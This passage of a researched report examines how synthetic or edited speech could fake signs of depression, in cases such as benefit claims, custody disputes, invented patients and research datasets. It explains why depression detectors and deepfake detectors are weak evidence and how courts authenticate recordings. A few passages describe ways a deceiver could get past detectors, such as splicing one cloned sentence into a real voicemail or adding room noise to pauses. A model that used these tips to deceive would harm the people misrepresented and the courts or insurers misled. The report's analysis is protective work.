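A case that lacks any of these elements is not fabrication. An actress who plays a depressed widow on the radio slows her speech and lets her voice drop, but her listeners know they are hearing a play. The students who practised on Katrina, the simulated patient with suicidal thoughts, knew that she was software. When researchers disclose that they have added synthetic speech to a detector's training data, nobody mistakes it for recordings of patients. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money deceives the grandmother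 about who is calling, but he does not need her to believe that her grandson is ill.

A harmless recording can become false evidence without any change to the sound if the audience believes it is real. If a student posted a session with Katrina online as a real therapy recording, listeners would draw conclusions about a patient who does not exist.

### Four kinds of deception

| What happens | Who is deceived | About what | Who loses |
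|---|---|---|---|
| A person fakes their own symptoms | An insurer, benefits office or clinician | How ill the person is | Whoever pays, and honest claimants who then meet more suspicion |
| Someone makes another person sound depressed | A court, employer or relative | How that person spoke, and so how well they are | The person imitated, and anyone who depends on them |
| Someone invents a patient | A health insurer, donor or regulator | Whether the patient exists | Whoever pays, and real patients if their care depends on the false record |
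| Undisclosed synthetic speech enters a research dataset | Researchers, and later the users of their detector | Whether the recordings come from people | Patients whom the detector misjudges |

A recording can be fabricated even when the conclusion it supports is true. Suppose a worker with diagnosed depression claims disability benefit, and her insurer asks for a week of voice diaries. She manages to record them only on her better days. Worried that she sounds too cheerful, she slows the recordings down and lowers the volume. Her illness is real, and the altered diaries may even give a fairer idea of her worst days. They are still fabricated, because the insurer believes it is hearing how she actually spoke. If it finds out, she could lose a valid claim.

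People also have reasons to hide symptoms. A pilot who fears losing his licence would want to sound well, and DepFlow's severity scale runs from "healthy" to "severe".

Recordings are hardest to judge when the words are genuine. In a custody dispute, a father gives the court a voicemail in which the mother says she will be late to collect their son from football. She did leave that message, but he has slowed it down, lengthened the pauses and made her voice quieter, so she sounds barely able to finish the sentence. Because the transcript is accurate, she has to persuade the court that she did not sound like that, which is much harder to remember and prove than what she said.

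The father's edit is fabrication if he concealed a change that affects the conclusion about her health. He might only have removed some traffic noise, which is not fabrication in itself. But even an honest edit can mislead. An aggressive noise filter, for example, may remove soft syllables and leave gaps that sound like hesitation.

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) classifies the harms of speech generators partly by how a person is exposed to them. Someone may be the subject of the speech, interact with the system, suffer because of it, or be unable to use it. In the custody case, the mother is the subject, while the son may suffer without hearing the recording. The judge is harder to classify because he is a victim of the deception, but he would also order the boy to live elsewhere.

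Synthetic speech can also be used to invent patients. A clinic might bill a health insurer for sessions that never took place and keep synthetic recordings as proof, or a company might play a regulator recordings of invented patients who appear to recover with its product. If the voices are not clones of real people, nobody will recognise their own voice and complain.

Research datasets are exposed to fabricated speech because many studies recruit strangers online. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025) tested an early depression detector from the American company Kintsugi. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues advertised on social media and paid eligible participants $5 to complete a PHQ-9 and describe their day. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 failed at least one eligibility criterion and 6,574 sent unusable audio, which left 14,898. Staff reviewed the surveys individually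 and removed incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent ones, such as entries from outside the United States and Canada. The totals do not separate fraud from the other failures, so they do not measure how common fraud was. A review of surveys could easily miss a participant who gave plausible answers and submitted a synthetic voice.

The damage from synthetic entries in a dataset would depend on their labels. If most of them had high PHQ-9 scores, a detector trained on the dataset could learn to recognise the speech generator instead of depression, as may have happened with DepressGEN. It would then look accurate on that dataset but miss real patients.

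### Why generators might make this a serious risk

None of these deceptions requires new technology in principle. The argument that speech generators make them a serious risk has four premises:

1. Software can produce speech with convincing depressive traits.
2. People who make decisions about others rely on how they sound.
3. Those people, or the detectors they use, would accept the fake as genuine.
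4. A generator lets a deceiver do something that lying, acting or ordinary editing would not.

If one of these is false in a given situation, the generator adds little risk there. Which ones are true varies across the four deceptions. For example, the synthetic speech has to sound like the mother in the custody case, but an invented patient can have any voice.

### What the software can supply

Voice cloning can reproduce depressive traits that a speaker already has. Someone with a recording of a woman made during an episode of depression might therefore wait until she had recovered, use it to generate new sentences in that voice, and present them as recent. This is an inference from the cloning study by Polle and colleagues, which compared groups of speakers and did not follow anyone from illness to recovery.

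It is harder to make a healthy person sound depressed. DepFlow has a setting for this purpose, but its speech does not closely match the original speaker's voice. Clinical accuracy may not matter to someone trying to deceive a judge or an employer. Slow, quiet speech is among the better-supported signs of depression, and ordinary audio software can change both speed and volume, so the father with the voicemail would not need a generator.

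Synthetic speech can therefore sound slow, subdued or sad, but there is no direct evidence that a clinician would recognise depression from such a voice alone.

### Who relies on a voice

In *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues write that clinicians observe a patient's tone, speech rate and fluency during a psychiatric assessment, along with body language and what the patient reports. Faked depressive speech would therefore distort one of several sources of information, and would matter most to someone who has only a recording.

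Software that judges depression from the voice is less used in medicine than the number of research papers might suggest. Still, companies had already put such tools to use when *Listening to the Mind* (Rodrigo and Duñabeitia, 2025) described vocal biomarkers, meaning measurable signs of illness in the voice, as "not yet formally used in clinical or real-world practice". Canary Speech offers software in the United States that analyses speech patterns to help clinicians screen adults for major depression and generalised anxiety, and leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. More than 80 schools in Cincinnati used an app from Clarigent Health to assess students' risk of suicide, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. A talking cartoon owl transcribed and analysed the students' counselling sessions. The company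 appears to have closed in early 2025, two months after the newspaper published an investigation of it.

Kintsugi also closed. It had sought clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. In slides for the agency, it described a study that compared its software with structured clinical interviews. The company later announced that it was ending its commercial operations and releasing its models to the public, so anyone can now download the detector it spent years preparing for clinics.

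The model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists research, support for clinical decisions and continuous monitoring as intended uses. It advises against diagnosis without clinical oversight, specifies at least 30 seconds of speech from a single English speaker, and warns that noise may reduce accuracy. A ten-second voicemail recorded at the edge of a football pitch would be too short, and background noise could make the result less accurate. But these instructions cannot stop a parent or an employer from running the software on whatever recording they have.

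#### EU limits

The EU's AI Act restricts some uses of such software. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the imbalance of power, which leaves employees and students in a weak position to refuse. The Act classes other emotion recognition as high-risk, but the special duties for that category have not yet taken effect.

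The ban has wide gaps. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, by the law firm CMS, lists a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice as an example of a permitted use. The ban also does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text alone or detect physical states such as pain or fatigue, even in the workplace.

A depression detector is hard to place in these categories because depression is an illness, but low mood is one of its main symptoms. An employer who screened employees' voices might face the charge that the software infers emotions, and could answer that its purpose is medical. The ban does not appear to cover a family court assessing a parent or an insurer assessing a customer, because neither is dealing with its own employees or students. So a party who wanted to submit a detector's result in either of the two disputes described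 earlier would probably have to worry more about the rules of evidence than about Article 5.

### How little a genuine recording proves

Even without any fabrication, a positive result from a depression detector is weak evidence. Abramenko and colleagues trained the detector that Kintsugi released on recordings from more than 23,000 people, and it achieved a sensitivity and a specificity of about 71%. It flags 71% of people whose PHQ-9 score is above the chosen threshold and correctly clears 71% of those below it. (The figures are averages over two thresholds, 10 and 15.)

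Suppose 1,000 people record themselves and 100 of them are depressed by this measure. The detector flags 71 of the 100. It also flags 29% of the other 900, which is 261 people. Of the 332 people flagged, 71 are depressed, or about 21%. The PHQ-9 itself does better at the same prevalence. Given the accuracy reported earlier, about 41% of the people it flagged would be depressed according to a clinical interview, whereas the detector's 21% is only the chance that a flagged person would have scored high on the questionnaire.

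A court or an insurer would not start from the average person, because there is usually some reason for suspicion. The general rule is

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

For this detector, the multiplier is 0.71 / 0.29, or about 2.4. A judge who thought a parent had a 50% chance of being depressed should raise that estimate to 71%, which is a real change but a poor basis for moving a child.

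The multiplier falls if the speech is cloned. When Abramenko and colleagues had cloned voices read a passage from *Frankenstein*, sensitivity and specificity both dropped to about 62%, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. If the person who submits the recording has already tested it on the detector and would have withheld a negative result, any recording they submit will test positive whether or not the speaker is depressed. The multiplier is then 1, which means the result is not evidence of depression.

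| Probability of depression before the result | After a positive result on a genuine recording | After a positive result on a clone reading a set text | If someone chose the recording because it tested positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 51% | 41% | 30% |
| 50% | 71% | 62% | 50% |

The last column is the strongest reason to care that the detector is public. A hospital that records its own patients controls which recordings the software receives. With a public detector, a parent who has two years of voicemails can choose which one to submit, without altering it. This is selective evidence rather than fabrication, but a court that sees only the result cannot tell the difference.

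The error rates also differ between women and men. In Mazur and colleagues' test of Kintsugi's earlier version, the detector wrongly flagged about 31% of women who were not depressed according to the questionnaire, compared with 16% of such men (specificities of 68.9% and 83.9%). If the newer model has the same difference, a healthy mother in a custody dispute is nearly twice as likely to receive a false positive as a healthy father. The earlier version detected 59.3% of the depressed men and 74% of the depressed women. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too few men, and that such software may come to associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression.

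About 69% of the detector's positive results in Mazur and colleagues' study were correct, but just over 45% of the participants had high PHQ-9 scores. At the 8.6% prevalence of major depressive episodes that the paper gives for the United States, about 20% of positive results would be correct. The accuracy figures also exclude people whose recordings led the detector to recommend further evaluation instead of giving a verdict, which happened with a fifth of the recordings. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence affects the result and say that the device is not a standalone test.

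The released model also barely distinguishes depression from anxiety, which would matter a great deal in a legal dispute. It scores the two conditions separately, but in tests by Abramenko and colleagues those scores had a correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.846 for the participants' questionnaire scores. A parent who is anxious about losing a child might therefore receive a high score for "depression", and the court could not tell from the scores which condition the model had detected.

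### Whether anyone would believe the fake

Officials have acted on synthetic voices. Hutiri and colleagues identified 35 reported incidents between 2019 and 2023 in which a speech generator led to harm. In several American "swatting" attacks, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report fake emergencies, including bomb threats. Police closed schools and hospitals or forced their way into people's homes. In another incident, someone generated the voices of dead children for social media videos in which clones of the children described their own murders.

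Neither example involved depressive traits. The swatting attacks are also weak evidence of how a court would treat a fabricated recording, because police who hear a bomb threat may have to act before they can check it. A family judge may have weeks, and the other parent has every reason to dispute the recording.

Research on persuasion suggests why this difference matters. *Vishing*, a survey of telephone fraud (Triantafyllopoulos, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways people come to accept a claim. They may examine the evidence carefully or rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems credible. Distraction and a lack of personal interest make shortcuts more likely. A manager who hears a colleague's flat, halting voicemail between meetings may conclude that the colleague is unwell without wondering whether the recording is authentic. The same manager might be more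 careful if a tribunal were going to examine the decision.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues predict that generators of emotional speech will considerably help telephone fraudsters persuade people to hand over money or passwords. It is plausible that people would believe synthetic speech used as false evidence of depression, but this is untested. Researchers could test it by playing genuine and synthetic recordings to clinicians, judges or insurance assessors and asking what they believed about each speaker.

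Depression detectors are less of an obstacle because they estimate severity from any speech they receive. Kintsugi's model produced scores for clones as well as for people. A separate deepfake detector or a forensic examiner might still stop such a recording. A deceiver would not always need a good imitation of depression, because Kintsugi's model flags 29% of healthy speakers even when their speech is unaltered.

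### What a generator adds

*Feigned Depression and Feigned Sleepiness* (2004), which long predates the current generators, partly supports Li and colleagues' view that speech is hard to manipulate on purpose. In the experiment, 22 healthy volunteers talked about a cartoon, counted from 1 to 10 and held an "a" sound for about five seconds. They did these tasks three times in one session, speaking normally, as if depressed and as if sleepy, in varying order. They did not know the purpose of the study.

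When the volunteers feigned depression, their speaking rate differed significantly from their normal rate, both in free speech and in counting. Their pitch range did not change significantly in any of the tasks. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, associates real depression with both slower speech and a narrower pitch range. The volunteers thus controlled their speaking rate but apparently not their pitch range.

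With only 22 people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in pitch range. It also measured voices, not listeners' reactions, so it does not show whether the volunteers would have fooled a doctor. Assessors should be cautious about interpreting slow speech, because the volunteers' speaking rate did not differ significantly between feigned depression and feigned sleepiness. A slow speaker could be depressed, tired, or pretending to be either.

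A generator could in principle produce the pattern of pitch variation that these volunteers could not. DepFlow does not seem to, because its severity setting has almost no consistent effect on pitch variation. Generators with emotional controls can change pitch, and a voice clone can preserve the original speaker's pattern.

A speech generator gives only a small advantage to people who fake their own symptoms, because they can already speak slowly, describe bad nights and give false answers on a questionnaire. They also cannot use it when an assessor interviews them in person. The disability claim is therefore the weakest of the four examples as an argument against speech generators, although it may be the first that comes to mind.

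Generators make a larger difference when the deceiver needs many voices. An actor can play one depressed patient, but an insurer would eventually notice that fifty patients sounded alike. Software can give each patient a new voice, as Liang and colleagues did for research with DepressGEN. This would make it cheaper to invent patients for a false billing record or to fill an online study with fictitious participants. For $5 a recording, repeatedly disguising one's own voice is hardly worth the trouble, but software can produce the recordings in bulk.

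Generators also help people who want to misrepresent someone else. Before cloning, a deceiver had to find a skilled mimic or work with words the person had recorded. A deceiver with a clone can produce sentences the person never said, such as a confession that she can no longer get out of bed, in a voice her family would recognise. Such a confession would probably influence a court more than any acoustic trait. It also gives her a specific statement to deny, and she may be able to show where she was or whom she was speaking to when she supposedly made it.

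She can't challenge the altered voicemail in the same way, because she admits that she left the message at that time and in those words. The alteration changed only how she sounded. The best evidence against the altered version is the original recording, which is on the father's phone.

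## Telling synthetic depressive speech from real speech

If the original voicemail is still on the father's phone, comparing it with his version would reveal the edits, but not whether the mother was depressed when she left the message. A dispute over such a recording can involve three questions: whether the audio is synthetic, whether the speaker is the person it seems to be, and whether that person was depressed at the time.

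Suppose the father had instead cloned the mother's voice from a message she left two years ago, during an episode of depression from which she has recovered. A deepfake detector, a model that estimates whether a recording is synthetic, might correctly flag the clone, and the court would then know that she never spoke those words. An expert in voice comparison might conclude that the voice is hers, because the clone is a good copy. A depression detector might also flag the clone, because it kept traits from the old recording. The court would still not know from these results how the mother is now.

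### When the voice matches

A forensic voice examiner compares a disputed recording with a genuine one and reports a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 means the similarity between the recordings is 30 times as probable if the same person spoke in both as if different people did. The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that software imitated the speaker.

In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) had a practising Czech examiner analyse 20 recordings of four public figures with the usual tools. The examiner knew that some might be synthetic. The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Four clones made with ElevenLabs, which also voiced Bossio-Botero and colleagues' simulated patients, received 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. The examiner did not flag the two clones with the highest ratios as possibly synthetic.

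Partly synthetic recordings were harder to detect. When ElevenLabs generated only one sentence in four, the examiner missed 75% of the recordings. The software calculates one ratio for the whole recording, so three genuine sentences can outweigh a synthetic one. Someone could exploit this by inserting a single synthetic sentence about not being able to get out of bed into a real voicemail.

The clone with a ratio of 32.7 had an average pitch of about 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in the genuine reference recording. This difference of four and a half semitones is far larger than the gap between depressed and non-depressed groups in Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues' pooled analysis. Even a convincing match therefore does not guarantee that the pitch, or any other trait that might suggest depression, is the speaker's own.

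The study had one examiner and four voices, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often. Its ElevenLabs clones date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to detect.

### How deepfake detectors work

Most current detectors have two parts, as Chen, Lee and colleagues explain in *Speaker Privacy and Security in the Big Data Era*. A feature extractor, usually a large model already trained on human speech, turns the recording into lists of numbers. A classifier then converts these into a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic. Researchers train the detector on recordings labelled genuine or synthetic and choose the score above which it flags a recording as synthetic.

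A detector of synthetic speech learns whatever distinguishes the real recordings from the synthetic ones in its training data. That difference may be an accident of how researchers made the recordings, such as the length of the silences. Jouaiti and Ma found the same weakness in depression detectors.

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) examines which parts of a recording drive the scores of three detectors. The widely used detector AASIST often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of synthesis, while CA-MHFA reacted to words that started or stopped abruptly. Natural breaths often counted as evidence of a human speaker, and heavy audio compression caused errors in all three detectors.

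These cues overlap with depressive traits. A depressed caller who pauses for longer leaves more silence in the recording, and a phone that suppresses background noise makes that silence cleaner. AASIST might therefore rate her genuine voicemail as more likely to be synthetic than a talkative friend's. A deceiver could also make a synthetic message seem less suspicious by adding faint room noise to the pauses. Both effects are guesses based on how the detectors behave on other speech.

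Some speech is hard to classify as synthetic or real. Chen and colleagues ask whether human speech should count as fake if a neural network has compressed it or disguised the speaker's identity. The mother's voicemail that the father slowed down is similarly hard to classify. She spoke every word, so the recording may not contain the traces of speech generators that a detector is trained to find.

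### Tests on emotional speech

Researchers have mostly trained detectors on neutral speech. *AffectDF* (Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more varied test, with about 260 hours of speech, 21 generation methods and five emotional states: neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised. The methods include text-to-speech and systems that change the speaker or the emotion in a recording.

The table gives equal error rates, where random guessing would score 50%. The first five detectors were trained on ASVspoof2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic recordings, and the last on ASVspoof5, a larger and more recent one.

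| Detector | On ASVspoof2019 | On AffectDF | AffectDF, neutral only | AffectDF, sad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.60% | 59.71% | 56.21% | 48.88% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 56.40% | 65.45% | 41.82% |
| XLSR-SLS | 0.56% | 44.91% | 59.94% | 32.12% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 0.20% | 29.78% | 28.52% | 21.42% |
| ProSDD | 0.42% | 31.04% | 31.70% | 24.08% |
| ProSDD, trained on ASVspoof5 | 19.04% | 12.49% | 16.25% | 13.83% |

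Detectors that made few errors on familiar material had error rates of about 30 to 60% on AffectDF. The lowest rate in the main comparison was 12.49%. Mahapatra and colleagues also asked three general-purpose AI models that accept audio whether speech was fake. The models' error rates were between 39.8% and 54.2%.

Mahapatra and colleagues attribute much of the detectors' failure to emotional variability. Their results make that doubtful for sadness, because every detector in the table did better on sad speech than on neutral speech. AffectDF also uses different generators from the older collections, and unfamiliar generators could make detection harder whatever the emotion.

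Training on emotional speech did not reliably improve detection. After training on AffectDF's training recordings, which come from only four speakers, ProSDD had an error rate of 48.14% on the AffectDF test. RawNet2, the simplest detector, had the lowest error rate with this training, 23.17%. Adding synthetic depressive speech to a detector's training data might be just as unreliable, especially if the speech comes from only a few voices.

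Most of the speech in AffectDF imitates actors, whereas voicemails and clinical interviews are spontaneous. Mahapatra and colleagues used three generators to imitate both acted and spontaneous speech. The best detector's error rate was 13.72% for the acted material and 23.11% for the spontaneous material. Much of the gap came from one generator, F5-TTS. Its error rate doubled from 18.5% to 37.1%, while the rate for another generator hardly changed. Some other detectors did better on spontaneous speech, and the two source collections differ in more than speaking style. The result is a good reason to test detectors on real voicemails, but it doesn't establish that spontaneous speech is generally harder for detectors.

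Emotion may affect detection more when it changes partway through a recording. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, compared speech that kept a steady emotion with speech that moved from one emotion to another. All seven detectors missed more fakes when the emotion changed in synthetic speech modelled on emotional online monologues, by 9.7 to 25.3 percentage points. In genuine conversations, a change of emotion raised false alarms by up to 24.4 points, although most detectors were already worse than guessing on those conversations. Changing emotion might therefore affect detection when a voice breaks into tears, but it would not be a factor in a uniformly flat voice.

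All of this evidence concerns emotion, and sadness is only a stand-in for depression. An actor reading a sad sentence may sound tearful and expressive, while a depressed patient may just sound quiet and slow. None of the 21 methods in AffectDF was designed to imitate depression, and no published study appears to have tested deepfake detectors on speech from DepFlow or DepressGEN.

#### What an error rate of 12.49% means

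Suppose an insurer runs the best detector on 10,000 voice diaries, 100 of which are fake. The detector flags about 88 of the fakes, but it also flags 12.49% of the 9,900 genuine diaries, or about 1,237. Only about 6.6% of the 1,325 flagged diaries are fake, and the insurer would wrongly suspect more than 1,200 honest people.

The same positive result is more likely to be correct in a court case where there is a specific reason to suspect a fake. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.8751 / 0.1249, or about 7. A judge who thought a recording had a 50% chance of being fake should raise that to about 88%.

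Both calculations are optimistic. Researchers find the equal error rate by adjusting the threshold after they know which test recordings are fake. An insurer or a laboratory has to set the threshold beforehand, and its recordings may differ from the ones in the test.

### Depressed and other atypical speakers

The closest evidence on depression comes from *HCFD* (Akhtar, Girish and Singh, 2026). Akhtar and colleagues passed recordings from DAIC-WOZ and EATD, the interview collections behind DepFlow and DepressGEN, through seven neural codecs. A neural codec compresses speech into codes and reconstructs the sound from them, and many speech generators use one to produce their final audio. A version of AASIST trained on a standard set of codec-processed speech classified only 48.6% of the English recordings and 45.8% of the Chinese ones correctly. A detector that Akhtar and colleagues designed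 for the task and trained on the two interview collections reached 97.0% and 94.4%, and it did nearly as well on codecs absent from its training.

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the failure of the standard detector, AASIST, largely to the way illness changes speech. The experiment cannot show this for depression, because the results cover each collection as a whole and only 56 of the 189 speakers in DAIC-WOZ and 30 of the 162 in EATD count as depressed. If AASIST did equally badly on the speakers without depression, the cause would lie in the recordings, not in depression. Comparing the two groups within each collection would answer the question.

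The specialised detector's success is also limited to codec copies, which repeat what a real person said with the original timing and intonation, so the detector had to find only the codec's traces. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test text-to-speech or voice conversion. If a telehealth service compressed its calls with a similar codec, the detector might flag genuine patients' speech as synthetic.

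Tests on stuttered speech suggest more clearly that detectors may mistake real speech for synthetic speech. *FairSSD* (2024) tested six detectors and found that their average equal error rate rose from 5.29% when the genuine speech was fluent to 36.31% when it was stuttered. Individual rates for stuttered speech ranged from 18% to 49%. The stuttered speech came from a different dataset, so differences in recording may explain part of the increase.

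Depression can make speech more halting and monotonous. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes a detector that relies only on the melody and rhythm of speech. Its developers warn that it could misclassify people who naturally speak in a monotone or have a speech disorder, though they state this as a limitation rather than a measured error rate. It would still be unwise to use such a detector to settle whether the flat speech in a recording is real.

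### What people hear

People are better at recognising whose voice a clone imitates than at noticing that it is a clone. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises experiments by Barrington and others in which participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Malinka and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 56 deepfake studies, with 86,155 participants, in which non-experts averaged 55.5% accuracy.

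Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played genuine and synthetic speech to 529 people in English or Mandarin and found that they could not reliably tell the two apart. Hearing examples of synthetic speech improved their accuracy only slightly.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at telling synthetic voices from human ones in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. They often mistook synthetic voices for human and human voices for synthetic. They cited pauses, hesitations, changes of tone and expressiveness as reasons for their choices, but current generators can imitate all of these.

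Listeners who regard hesitation as a human trait may trust a synthetic depressive voice because it pauses. They may also mistake a depressed person's flat voice for a machine's if they expect people to sound expressive. The scam-call study did not include depressed speakers, so it is unclear which error would be more common.

Experts make mistakes too. Malinka and colleagues also asked two forensic examiners to judge single sentences by ear, without a reference recording. In Czech, their working language, the first examiner correctly accepted all 16 sentences from genuine recordings but caught only 4 of 16 from ElevenLabs clones. The second caught all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 20 and 21 correct out of 32, but their errors would have different consequences. The first examiner could accept a clone used to accuse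 a mother, while the second could reject a patient's genuine message. Neither examiner made an error with high confidence, so a court should ask how sure an expert is of their conclusion.

### When a genuine recording is called fake

As people learn about deepfakes, it becomes easier to deny that a damaging recording is real, an effect called the "liar's dividend". For example, an employee might leave his manager a genuine voicemail saying that the workload has made him ill and he cannot cope. If he later sues, the company could argue that he generated it.

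A detector could wrongly support such a denial. At an error rate of 12.49%, it flags one genuine recording in eight. If depressed speech caused as many errors as stuttered speech did, it would flag more than one in three, and a positive result would multiply the odds of a fake by only about 1.8. A judge who initially thought a recording was 50% likely to be fake should then raise that to about 64%, rather than the 88% that the 12.49% error rate would justify. Nobody has measured the error rate for depressed speakers, so the company's expert could not tell the court which figure applies.

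Outside court, the time spent checking whether a message is real may do more harm than someone's denial that it is. If a woman gets a voice message in which her brother says he can't go on, she should call him or go to his house before trying to find out whether the message is synthetic. If it is fake, she has lost an hour. Even if a detector labels the message synthetic, she still won't know whether he is safe, because a person in danger can also be the target of a cruel imitation.

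Judges have begun to resist unsupported claims that recordings are fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises non-binding guidance for Canadian judges. Under this guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand. They should decide based on the rest of the evidence. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

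American judges take a similar approach. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, a survey published by the Federal Judicial Center in March 2026 indicated that an unsupported claim that evidence is a deepfake would fail in most federal courtrooms. This protects the employee with the genuine voicemail but is harder on the mother with the cloned voice, who may at first have little to offer except her word that she never said it.

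### Authentication in court

In US federal courts, Rule 901 requires the party who offers a recording to show that it is what they claim it is, as Esquire Solutions' *Federal Experts Weigh Rule Changes for Deepfake Evidence* explains. The judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the recording genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. A witness who knows the speaker can identify the voice, and other evidence may include the original file, phone records or testimony from the person who made the recording.

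Voice cloning weakens the first of these. If people mistake a good clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, a sister could sincerely identify a computer-generated voice as her sibling's. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the three legal scholars argue that the federal rules rest on the assumption that people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they cannot. The listening studies give good reason to doubt that people can tell the difference.

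The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted Rule 901(c) for disputes over alleged deepfakes. The party alleging a deepfake would first have to present evidence of one. The party offering the recording would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic, a stricter requirement than the present one. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that in 2025 the committee decided to keep the draft ready in case problems arose rather than publish it for comment.

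A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence openly produced by AI, such as a depression detector's score. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the latest published draft. A party who offered such a score without an expert would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the software applied those methods reliably to the case. Ordinarily the party would still need an expert to explain the system, and would have to notify the other side in advance. The father could not simply run Kintsugi's public model on a voicemail and give the jury the result. The same requirements would apply to a deepfake detector's output.

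Neither proposal is in force. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend action on Rule 707, revised it and put off both subjects for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the two rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

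Only 15 of the 931 judges in the Federal Judicial Center's survey had faced a challenge to alleged deepfake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The main argument for waiting is that courts have seen few cases, but the low count is weak evidence that few fakes reach court, because nobody challenges a recording that fools everyone. The article also reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about the difficulty of establishing what is genuine.

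Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report the speaker's identity and the recording's origin separately. They would allow an expert opinion to include a detector's score only if the detector has been tested under conditions like those of the case, including the language, the type of generator, the compression and the length of the recording. Without such tests, the expert should call the origin inconclusive. This is probably the right finding for most disputed recordings of depressive speech, because the published tests do not cover cloned or generated depressive speech.

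The draft rules would do little to help the mother with the slowed voicemail. Custody cases belong to state courts, which have their own rules of evidence, and draft Rule 901(c) concerns material fabricated by generative AI, not changes made with ordinary audio software. The father can also truthfully say that the voice and words are hers. Her lawyer would need to ask whether the recording is the message as she left it, and request the original file or a copy from the phone company.

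## Stereotypes: whose depression the synthetic voice represents

The slowed voicemail in the custody case can mislead a judge only if the judge expects depressed people to sound slow and quiet. Synthetic speech could strengthen that expectation even when nobody means to deceive. If the depressed voices in training courses, online videos and research datasets come from a few generators that make them all sound much the same, listeners may come to expect depressed people to sound that way. Li and colleagues name this risk but neither define nor test it.

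### What makes a picture a stereotype

A stereotype is a fixed, simplified picture of a group that people apply to its members regardless of their differences. It often contains some truth, so it is easy to confuse with an average, a caricature or a biased sample. Suppose depressed people are silent for 30% of an interview on average, with individuals ranging from 15% to 50%, and other people average 25%.

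| Picture | What someone does | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average | States that depressed people are silent for 30% of the interview on average | Nothing, unless a listener expects 30% from every patient |
| Caricature | Makes synthetic patients silent for 60% of the interview | The difference is real but far too large |
| Biased sample | Records only hospital patients, who average 40% | Depressed people outside hospital are missing |
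| Stereotype | Makes every synthetic patient silent for about 30% | Patients at 15% and 50% have disappeared |

The stereotyped patients have the correct average, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the stereotyping. To detect it, the researcher would have to measure how much the patients differ from one another.

Suppose a synthetic patient speaks slowly and flatly about gloomy subjects, and each of these three traits occurs in 60% of real patients. If the traits are independent, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of patients have all three. Slow and flat speech probably occur together to some extent, which would raise the figure, but it could not exceed 60%. A course that used only this patient could therefore misrepresent most depressed people, even though each trait alone is typical. The same patient would do no harm among many different ones, because some depressed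 people sound like this. A single recording is therefore rarely enough to show that a generator produces stereotypes.

The meaning of a trait also depends on what the speaker is talking about. *ParaCalib* (2026) argues that most depression detectors treat a vocal pattern as the same evidence in any context. For example, a long pause is ordinary grief when it comes before a dead brother's name, but it might concern a doctor when it comes before the speaker's own address.

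### How the picture narrows

Hand-written rules can apply a group's general tendency to every member. Liang and colleagues list slower speech, lower volume, a monotonous tone and limited pitch variation as the main acoustic signs of depression. They report only one group of settings for compression, muffling, slowing and pauses, which they used for all 48 synthetic patients in DepressGEN. The voices and answers vary, but the rules don't allow for a depressed person who talks fast or restlessly, even though the PHQ-9 question about slowness also covers restlessness.

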